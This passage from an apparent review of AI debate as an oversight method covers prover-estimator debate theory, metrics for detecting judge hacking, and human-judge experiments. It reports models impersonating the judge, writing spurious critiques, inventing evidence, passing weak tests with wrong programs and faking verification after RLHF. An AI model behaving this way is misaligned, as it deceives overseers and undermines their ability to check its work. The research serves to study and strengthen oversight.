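Human judgements vary, so the paper also has a version for steps without a fixed answer. Its example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, with an instruction to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out a study and says there's a 75% chance a person would call it flawed. Bob disagrees and stops the debate. The judge puts this one question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%. Under this version, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time.

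That guarantee assumes that if no such percentage moves by more than one point, the probability of a final "yes" moves by at most *K* points. The number of human judgements grows with the square of *K*, so the method saves work only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. Even with *K* = 1, the constants in the proof imply about 20 million samples to settle a single dispute, although such proofs are rarely optimized for small constants.

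The larger drawback is that Alice must write out an argument that people could fully check if they had the time. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) compare this to asking a programmer to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements accurately.

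### Giving odds instead of naming the error

Prover-estimator debate again lets the debaters explore only part of an argument. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of saying which one is false. Alice, the prover, has to show that his odds are wrong.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small opening reward if a random draw at Bob's odds agrees with her.
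2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into *q* sub-claims.
3. Bob gives odds for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A random draw at those odds picks one combination, which settles whether the current claim would be true. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
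5. Alice picks a sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. In the last round, the human judge decides the claim that remains. Alice gains or loses by the gap between that judgement and Bob's probability.

The debate between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. The stakes rise each round, so if a false estimate is exposed late in the debate, Bob loses more than he gained from it earlier.

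Suppose the 100-step argument has ten groups of ten steps, with one wrong step that nobody can locate. Alice claims the conclusion is true. Bob knows it is false and gives it a probability of 0%. Alice then makes ten sub-claims, one for each group. Bob says exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with his 0% for the conclusion, because if any group fails, the conclusion fails. Alice earns nothing in this round.

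She picks a group and splits it into its ten steps. There is a 10% chance that the error is somewhere in this group, so Bob gives each step a 1% chance of being wrong. His odds are consistent again. Alice picks a step, and the judge checks it. Suppose Alice has said that 99% is too low. The step is correct 99 times in 100, and she gains 0.01. Once in 100 times it is wrong, and she loses 0.99. Her average gain is

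0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

If she says 99% is too high, her average gain is also zero. The same holds for any number *q* of sub-claims with one hidden error. Bob gives each a probability of 1 − 1/*q*, and Alice gains nothing on average whichever way she bets. When Bob had to name the wrong step, Alice won 99 out of 100 debates with this argument.

### Odds that Alice can't beat

Bob's odds work because they are computationally indistinguishable from the truth. If a tossed coin has landed but is covered, people who can't see it can't expect to make money betting against 50% odds. Similarly, Bob's odds are indistinguishable from the truth if no test Alice has the computing power to run can, on average, tell the true answers from answers drawn at those odds.

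In real arguments, unlike in this example, errors are more likely in some groups than in others. If Alice can tell that the third group is the most likely to contain an error, Bob's odds have to reflect that or she will profit from it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that suitable odds always exist, and that a Bob with somewhat more computing power than Alice can produce them. To prove this, they start with equal odds for every combination of answers. Whenever one of Alice's possible tests exposes a difference between the odds and the truth, they adjust the odds to remove it. After a limited number of adjustments, none of her tests exposes a difference.

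But nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but training still has to find him. The bound on Bob's work also includes a factor of *q*·2^(3*q*), because he has to consider every combination of sub-claims. This factor is 128 for two sub-claims and about ten billion for ten. The paper therefore assumes that *q* is small.

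Bob and Alice must also know similar things. In the comments on a 2025 post about the protocol, Irving explained that the protocol assumes they are two copies of the same model, or similar models. If Alice is much stronger, she may see errors in Bob's odds that he can't.

### Arguments that survive small doubts

Bob can use the same odds against a sound argument. Suppose all 100 steps are correct, but he gives the conclusion 0%, each group 90% and each step 99%. Alice knows that every estimate is too low, but Bob's odds are consistent, so she gains nothing until the last round. The judge then confirms a step that Bob gave 99%, and she gains 0.01. Her score differs from a liar's by only that amount, which is no better than checking one step at random.

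The protocol does better when an argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims has ρ = 10, because ten 1% doubts can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion.

Now suppose Alice claims that most of twelve studies favour a drug, and eight of them do. To deny this, Bob must claim that at least two of the eight are misreported. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly, he has to give each of the eight a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ = 4. Alice picks one of them, the judge looks it up, and she gains 0.25. With 1,200 studies and the same proportions, Bob would still have to give each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong. If the argument instead needed all 1,200 claims to be true, he could give each one less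 than a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in an argument with *d* levels that is ρ-stable throughout, an honest Alice who can answer every sub-question earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does. If she often answers wrongly, a good Bob can hold her average below that. Training needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates to detect the difference. For two levels, that is about 16 debates when ρ is 4 and 100 when ρ is 10. The guarantee applies to average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question.

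The first version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the ones before it, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each sub-claim on its own. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarized the earlier version in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. They said that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, but left open how often that is true in practice. They also asked whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell that they were independent.

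If Alice's only arguments are unstable, she loses on average even when she is right. The protocol's designers consider this the safe way to fail because it leads to false rejections instead of false acceptances. In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the formal work but argued that it doesn't solve her original examples. A judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, but she thought it was difficult to do this without throwing out honest arguments that look the same.

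The RSA-2048 debate supports her point. The honest proof fails if any step fails, so it is about as unstable as an argument can be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and reserve prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This combination would handle RSA-2048 and the drug studies, but not a long informal argument in which every step matters.

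A robust argument may not need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives single-prover protocols for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. A liar would have to corrupt many judgements to change the result, so the judge can find the fraud by spot checks. If at least 10% of the judgements must be false, 30 random checks will miss all the false ones at most about 4% of the time. The prover must also show that it asked the human judge the right questions, which requires a precise description of the computation. The paper cites a proof that no such method works for every computation, since a result that depends on every judgement may force the judge to check them all.

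None of this protects against a judge who is predictably wrong. A reader of the 2025 post pointed out that Alice both writes the sub-claims and chooses which one to pursue, and Irving agreed this was a big issue.

### Few experiments so far

There is very little evidence about how this works with language models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first full experiment with prover-estimator debate. They trained small Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, as both prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages. They trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), and rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

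Neither model learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims went off topic, and the estimator's probabilities were almost all near 50% even though it had the passage. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training and did no better.

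Guan and Hou's results don't establish their explanation, which is a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what this kind of training can teach. The smallest prover barely changed during training, so it can't show where the incentives would lead a model that did learn. The debates were also shallow, and the researchers didn't measure obfuscation. The experiment shows that small models can't easily play this game, which is a practical problem, but it provides little evidence about the theory.

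There also seems to be no published measurement of how often language models trained to win debates produce obfuscated arguments. Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the original physics debates had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Experiments with short texts or easy problems may never give a debater room to hide a flaw, so good results there don't show that the problem has gone away.

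Barnes called for experiments with well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. These experiments would test whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Jacob Pfau, who has worked on the debate safety case, suggested debating whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it isn't clear what independent evidence for that would look like.

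## How can anyone tell that a judge has been fooled?

Researchers usually test the judge on questions with known answers. They hide the answers from the judge, then compare its verdicts with them. For a maths problem, they compare the proposer's final answer with a reference answer. For a programming problem, they run the proposer's code on test cases that nobody in the debate has seen.

A test of whether a judge has been fooled is only as reliable as its answer key. Elasky and colleagues looked for suitable tasks and found that most benchmarks were either too easy for current models or unreliably labelled. Their debates on one coding benchmark revealed that some problems had tests that didn't match their descriptions. If a judge reads such a description correctly and agrees with a sound critique, it will look as if the critic fooled her.

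Answer keys also tend to cover only the final answer. In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a solution counts as correct if it ends in the right number, even if the reasoning is faulty. If a critic correctly points out a faulty step and the judge rejects the solution because of it, the judge's verdict counts as wrong.

### Four outcomes, three scores

When judging a single answer, a judge can accept a correct answer (true positive, TP), reject a wrong one (true negative, TN), accept a wrong one (false positive, FP, or false acceptance) or reject a correct one (false negative, FN, or false rejection).

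Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).

If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything without reading it has an accuracy of 70%. This distorts comparisons between protocols, because consultancy makes judges more willing to accept whatever the consultant proposes. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and wrong answers and takes the average:

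F1 for correct answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

macro-F1 = the mean of the two.

The judge who accepts everything gets 0.82 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so her macro-F1 is only 0.41.

Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

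It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. For the judge who accepts everything, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.

Suppose a judge rules on 100 answers, 70 of which are correct. During training, the critic learns to attack every answer harshly, whether or not it is flawed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
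| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 63 | 21 |
| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 7 | 49 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 24 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient is (63 × 24 − 6 × 7) / √(69 × 70 × 30 × 31) ≈ 0.69 before, and (21 × 29 − 1 × 49) / √(22 × 70 × 30 × 78) ≈ 0.29 after.

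With the critic, the judge rejects 49 correct answers instead of 7, and she would be more accurate if she accepted everything. Counting only false acceptances would hide this problem, because they fell from 6 to 1. Her acceptances are still informative, since 21 of the 22 answers she accepts are correct, but her rejections are much less so, because only 37% of the answers she rejects are wrong, down from 77%.

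Kenton and colleagues chose MCC because it uses all four outcomes and can show when a judge has become too lenient or too harsh. They take a fall in MCC during training as the sign of judge hacking. However, MCC also depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers, which training changes. Suppose the proposer improves from 70 correct answers out of 100 to 90, while the judge still rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. Her accuracy rises from 87% to 89%, but her MCC falls from 0.69 to 0.56, even though she is no easier to fool. Reporting the two error rates alongside any combined score therefore helps.

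### What the debate changed

A judge's score after a debate doesn't show what the debate contributed, because the judge may already have known the answer. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for a verdict both before and after the debate.

Average accuracy can hide changes in a judge's verdicts. In one of their experiments, they instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from either a true or a false general belief about a scientific topic. After consultancy, its overall accuracy on specific questions went from 51.5% to 48%, which looks like almost no effect. But accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the model started from the true belief, and rose from 11% to 21% when it started from the false one. The consultants had changed many verdicts in both directions. Measuring how often an argument fools a judge therefore requires counting the verdicts that were right before the argument and wrong afterwards.

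### Warning signs during training

If a proposer wins more often during training without being right more often, it is probably learning to exploit the judge. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for this pattern without training a model. It estimated the effect of best-of-*n* selection by the judge's rating, for *n* up to 20, and plotted the proposer's win rate against its accuracy as *n* grew. With no critic, accuracy fell on coding problems as the win rate rose, but accuracy on visual puzzles rose by about 20 percentage points. This test takes less compute than training, but it can't reveal tricks that a model would learn during training because they work on many questions.

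The proposer's accuracy can also keep rising while the critic fools the judge. In the worked example, a correct answer's chance of acceptance fell from 90% to 30%, and a wrong answer's fell from 20% to about 3%. Correct answers are still more likely to be accepted than wrong ones, though the gap shrank from 70 percentage points to about 27, so training can still improve the proposer, but more slowly. Kenton and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment in which the proposer became more accurate even though the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques. To detect that the judge is being fooled in this way, researchers have to track how often it rejects correct answers.

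Arcadia Alignment cares more about the proposer's accuracy after training than the judge's. This makes sense if developers will use the proposer without a debate. But Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to propose answers and to critique them, so the model that would give the answers also kept any skill it gained at writing spurious critiques.

Testing the model on new problems, the standard check for overfitting, may not reveal judge hacking either. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones when the reward came from an AI judge than when it came from an answer key. They suggest that an AI judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a trick that fools the judge on training problems will also earn high rewards on new ones.

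A steady win rate is also ambiguous, because both players may have stopped learning or both may be changing at the same pace. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues saved copies of the model throughout training and had each proposer face critics from slightly earlier and later in training. If later proposers beat the same critic more often, the proposer was still learning. The proposer seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and the critic after about 25%. They found no clear sign that the players were cycling between strategies.

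These matches measure skill at winning, which could come from better mathematics or better manipulation. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), more skilled debaters should produce more accurate verdicts as long as they get better at refuting arguments as well as making them. Researchers can check this by testing whether the judge is more accurate in debates between later copies of the debater than in debates between earlier ones.

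Once training is over, "performance gap recovered" measures how much of the possible improvement a protocol achieved:

performance gap recovered = (debate − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

Each term is the proposer's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues trained the baseline proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and the ceiling proposer on the answer key. Peak accuracy was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the ceiling, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between baseline and ceiling.

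That 45% is a gain of only two percentage points. It also depends heavily on the ceiling, which came from a single training run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the low end of its 95% interval, the same gain would be about two thirds of the gap. The researchers also needed the answer key to find each run's peak, and a developer without one wouldn't know when to stop training.

### How much the truth pays

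In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong target. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In a small test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer to school maths problems more than 90% of the time. A judge using OpenTrust would therefore be over 90% accurate with no oversight, but would believe every lie if the model began to lie. Judge accuracy mixes up how honest the model already is with how well the protocol would deal with a dishonest one.

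They also object to the usual comparisons. A judge who decides alone may have less information than one who reads a debate, so debate can look good just because it gives the judge more information. Consultancy with randomly assigned answers is so easy to beat that beating it doesn't help in choosing between two serious protocols.

Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. For each question, researchers run the protocol once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one:

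ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the model has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the model has argued for that. The two needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the ASD is zero and the model has no incentive to be honest.

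When two identical debaters write simultaneously, the transcript is the same whichever side researchers score, so ASD is equivalent to scoring the judge. In consultancy, the two runs produce different transcripts, so the two measures can give different results.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school maths problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and stronger models, some with calculators, were the debaters and consultants. The researchers used a version of ASD based on the Brier score. This version equals twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it can't exceed 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37.

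Debate has a much smaller lead over the other baselines. A judge who heard no arguments scored 1.24, and one who read a one-sided argument without asking questions scored 1.23. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, could probably solve many of these problems itself, so its prior knowledge may account for much of debate's score. Consultancy did worse than no argument, and the researchers suspect that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

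The choice of formula can also determine whether the score rises or falls. If the acceptance rates in the worked example were probabilities, *p*(true) would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and *p*(false) from 0.2 to 0.033. The Brier version, which depends on the difference between the probabilities, would fall from 1.40 to 0.53. The logarithmic version would rise from 1.50 to 2.20 because it depends on their ratio, so the spurious critiques would count as an improvement. When the proposer's reward is its share of the judge's votes, the difference better measures how much it gains by being right.

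Both versions rely on instructing a model to argue for a false answer, and a model that lies on request may lie less skilfully than one that training has made deceptive. Averaging over questions also hides rare failures. A judge whose only mistake is about the number 91 would do very well on average, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work also look at a protocol's worst scores.

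### Did the judge check anything?

All of these measures are based on the verdict, but a judge can reach the right verdict by luck or by agreeing with a debater who happens to be right. Elasky and colleagues therefore also examined how judges explained their decisions. They gave Claude Opus the transcripts and a questionnaire about, for example, whether the judge had worked anything out independently or relied on the participants' statements. They sorted the results into four kinds of reasoning.

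In one version of the earlier $80 coat example, the proposer says the two 25% changes cancel out, and the critic objects that the rise applies to $60.

- Verification means doing the work independently. The judge calculates a quarter of $60 and gets $75.
- A shortcut means repeating a claim as if that confirmed it. The judge writes that the proposer has shown the changes cancel out.
- Frame inheritance means checking an answer against the proposer's account of the problem instead of the problem itself. The judge confirms that 25 minus 25 is zero.
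- Rationalisation means building a plausible case for the wrong verdict. The judge decides that shops must always calculate percentages from the original price.

This kind of coding can help explain why a critic fails to improve a judge's verdicts. In these experiments, the judges that benefited from a critic nearly always verified, while the others verified less often with a critic than without one.

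It can be hard to tell whether a judge has checked a program or only appeared to. In one debate, a program printed 4 for the input 0 when it should have printed 1. The critic warned that the program failed on that input. The judge, a small open-weight model, responded with a neat table of test cases, and one row said the code handled 0 separately and printed 1. The code contained no such instruction. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence, and a reader who trusted the table would have thought the judge had been careful.

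The coding also needs checking. Elasky and colleagues used a single AI reviewer and hadn't yet compared its labels with a person's. They also added categories partway through without reviewing the earlier transcripts again. They trust large differences, such as a shortcut rate of 5% in one set of transcripts and 94% in another, more than exact percentages. This is reasonable if the reviewer makes the same mistakes about every judge. But one of the judges was Claude Opus 4.5, and the reviewer, also a Claude Opus model, found verification in 98% to 100% of that judge's correct verdicts. A reviewer from another developer, or a person reading a sample, could show whether sharing a model family with the judge affected the reviewer's labels.

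### When nobody has the answers

Almost all of these methods need an answer key, while debate is meant for tasks that don't have one. Developers can still have experts label a small sample from the real task. Elasky and colleagues recommend using such a sample to check whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, and relying on debate only where it does.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often the judge accepts wrong answers. If the sample contains 30 wrong answers and the judge accepts 6, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 37%. The sample also has to include answers and critiques from the latest version of the trained model, because training selects for mistakes that get past the judge.

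Another option is to replace the answer key with a stronger AI model that isn't used to compute the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this with a "gold-standard" judge. Models trained on the verdicts of weaker judges that reasoned before deciding also scored well with the gold-standard judge, but they did so by producing adversarial outputs. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that uses an AI judge. A second judge can therefore share the first one's weaknesses, so their agreement doesn't rule out that the model has fooled both.

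A judge's confidence may help to identify doubtful verdicts. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment were right in 61.3% of their verdicts overall, and in 75% of those they gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which made up only about 28% of the total. But nobody had trained the debaters to persuade these judges. Training that rewards debaters for raising the judge's confidence could make confidence a much less useful signal.

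Some warning signs are visible in the transcripts even without labels. In the run without a critic, Kenton and colleagues saw the proposer begin inserting comments that impersonated the judge, while the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Developers could watch for changes like these and examine the transcripts closely when they appear. But short assessments don't prove that a judge is failing. When the researchers used a weaker judge, its responses got shorter under every protocol, including the one that best preserved the quality of its verdicts.

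Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so Kenton and colleagues argue for protocols that stay accurate through long training. They can test for this on mathematics, but they don't yet know whether a protocol that stays accurate there will stay accurate on tasks where correctness is a matter of judgement.

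## Are human judges fooled?

People often give up a correct answer when a single model argues against it. They do so much less often when a second model argues back, but they still reach many wrong verdicts. This evidence took several years to gather, and the first two experiments found that debate didn't help people.

### Questions about stories

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for right or wrong answers to questions about them. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

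The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They could open the story, but at 5,000 words it was too long to read in that time. On some questions they had only the story, on others they also had both writers' quotations, and on others they had the quotations and the arguments.

Judges did best with the quotations alone, and the arguments did not clearly help. In a later survey of 91 judges, those who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who hadn't. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy, and a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments.

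Each writer had argued without seeing the other side's case, so the arguments contained no rebuttals. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. Judges were still about as accurate without the arguments as with them.

A year later, Michael and colleagues found that judges who couldn't open the story at all did clearly better with debate, answering correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Judges also did better in debates when the debaters were humans rather than less skilled AIs, but in consultancies they did worse with the humans.

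Khan and colleagues then used language models as debaters and collected 953 judgments from 21 people in the final test. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Consultancy raised this to 78% and debate to 88%, close to the 89% that people achieved on similar questions when they could read the story. Counting only the debate verdicts that judges gave with at least 75% confidence, which made up 65% of the total, raised accuracy to 94%.

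The researchers also read every debate that ended in a wrong verdict. The most common cause was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. Skillful lies misled the judges less often than ordinary lies that the honest debater failed to answer well.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, mainly through best-of-*n* selection. Verdicts were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because selection helped the correct side more than the incorrect one. In consultancy, selection helped wrong answers more, and accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that models already argue well for the truth after their usual training, so selection has more room to improve their deceptive arguments.

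This trend is encouraging, but it comes from debates that GPT-4-Turbo judged. The human judges saw debaters at only one level of persuasiveness. The evidence that debate works better for human judges when debaters are more skilled comes from Michael and colleagues' comparison of human and AI debaters, but the two groups may have differed in more than skill.

### How much the hidden story explains

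Debate may have helped these judges partly by giving them quotations from a story they couldn't read. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people were 28 percentage points more accurate with debate than with no help, and 18 points more accurate with consultancy, even though the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Much of the improvement therefore didn't require an opponent and may have come from the quotations, which were also what helped judges in Parrish and colleagues' first experiment.

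Lies are also easier to answer in debates about a hidden text than in many other disputes. If a liar quotes a misleading passage, the honest debater can quote a clearer one, and the software verifies that both quotes are real. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a liar could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

When two experts disagree about a proof, the judge usually has the same proof they do but can't tell which of them has reasoned correctly. In Kenton and colleagues (2024), once AI judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate no longer consistently beat having the judges answer alone.

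Hidden information is still a realistic problem, since an AI system may have read thousands of documents that its supervisor hasn't. Having an opponent also helped, as debate beat consultancy by ten points. But this result shows that people can weigh quotations from two sides, which is easier than finding a flaw in a long argument.

### Models that learn what people approve

In most of these experiments, the researchers told a model to defend a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether models learn to mislead people without being told to. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on human ratings. Asking people to rate every output is too expensive, so developers usually train a second model to predict their ratings and use its predictions as the reward.

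The researchers trained small models to answer questions about stories, with an argument for each answer, and to write programs. For the stories, they tried two rewards. One predicted the general preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website, and the other predicted the kind of judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected. In a pilot study, people typically checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the collection.

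They then asked people to check outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. For the stories, 35 people had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

Training barely made the outputs more correct, but people approved more of them. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points for answers about stories with the general reward, 6.0 points with the more specific reward, and 14.3 points for programs. People also approved more of the wrong outputs. The share of wrong answers about stories that they approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specific one. For wrong programs, the share rose by 18.3 points. After training with the specific reward, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers about stories, more than the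 50% expected from random guessing.

The models had learned to choose evidence selectively, invent it, or build consistent arguments on false claims. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Some programs were partly wrong but passed every test the students wrote. A detector based on a model's internal activity did no better than chance at spotting these wrong outputs, although it was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

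Three minutes is too little time to check an argument against a long story, so these results apply to hurried reviewers. They also aren't direct evidence about debate, because nobody was there to point out an invented quotation. The setup is close to open consultancy, but the results also show that ordinary training can produce misleading arguments even when no one asks for them.

### Judges who already have an opinion

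In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. They recruited 34 judges who held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. The judges assessed 121 factual claims from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles.

Judges said whether they thought a claim was true, took part in a three-round debate or consultancy, and then answered again. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, played the debaters and consultants and could cite sources. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

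| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. The sceptical judges' final accuracy did not differ significantly between consultancy and debate.

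Most of the damage came when consultants argued for a wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. In about half of these 140 sessions, the judge gave up the right answer. Mainstream judges did so 60% of the time and sceptics 39%. Some of this is ordinary wavering, since about 10% of judges gave up a right answer even when the consultant agreed with it.

Mainstream judges who started with the right answer were much less likely to give it up in debates (about 13%) than in consultancies (36%). The consultancy figure includes sessions in which the consultant was telling the truth, while every debate included someone arguing for the wrong answer.

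Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Their stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, where lower is better. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy and only slightly worse than they did after debate.

### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues published a newer comparison in October 2026, with 507 human judgments across five experiments. They picked ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each topic, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model from Anthropic, argued for the statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. There was no hidden text, and the debaters had no tool for certifying quotations.

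One pair of statements is about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. In one debate, the model defending the false statement argued that you can't ban something that doesn't exist. Concorde did exist, and it entered service in 1976, so the argument fails even though it sounds decisive.

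Each person judged only one exchange. Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Consultancy nevertheless raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started unusually low. With 92 people in the group, its final accuracy of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing, and its nine-point lead over the consultancy group could also be chance. Using such verdicts as a training reward would give a model a very noisy signal.

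The individual changes of mind are stronger evidence. In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who started wrong corrected themselves, and only 4 of the 38 who started right (about 11%) switched to a wrong answer. In the consultancy group, 16 of the 39 who started wrong corrected themselves, but 18 of the 41 who started right (about 44%) switched to a wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues found similar rates of switching from right to wrong among mainstream judges on a very different subject.

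Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read a debate about the ban on supersonic flights might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. This group was right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered the debated question. Neither group did significantly better than chance.

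The debaters were not trained to win, and they argued for statements the researchers had assigned. The researchers wrote these statements themselves and did not have experts check them. The experiment therefore measures how people cope with an ordinary model defending a plausible falsehood. Debaters that had learned which falsehoods people believe most readily might mislead people more often.

### Pooling several verdicts

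To test the theoretical case for juries, Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The members of each group never met. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in any of the human experiments.

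Most of that rise came from the debate, which also helped individual judges. Single judges in a similar pool were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so combining votes weighted by confidence added only about four points. If three such judges made independent mistakes, a simple majority would be right about 67% of the time. The actual majority was right 62.5% of the time, which could mean that the same debates misled several judges at once, but 72 groups are too few to tell.

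Letting people discuss the debate didn't help. In another experiment, small groups talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people each discussed the debate with two AI models instead, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

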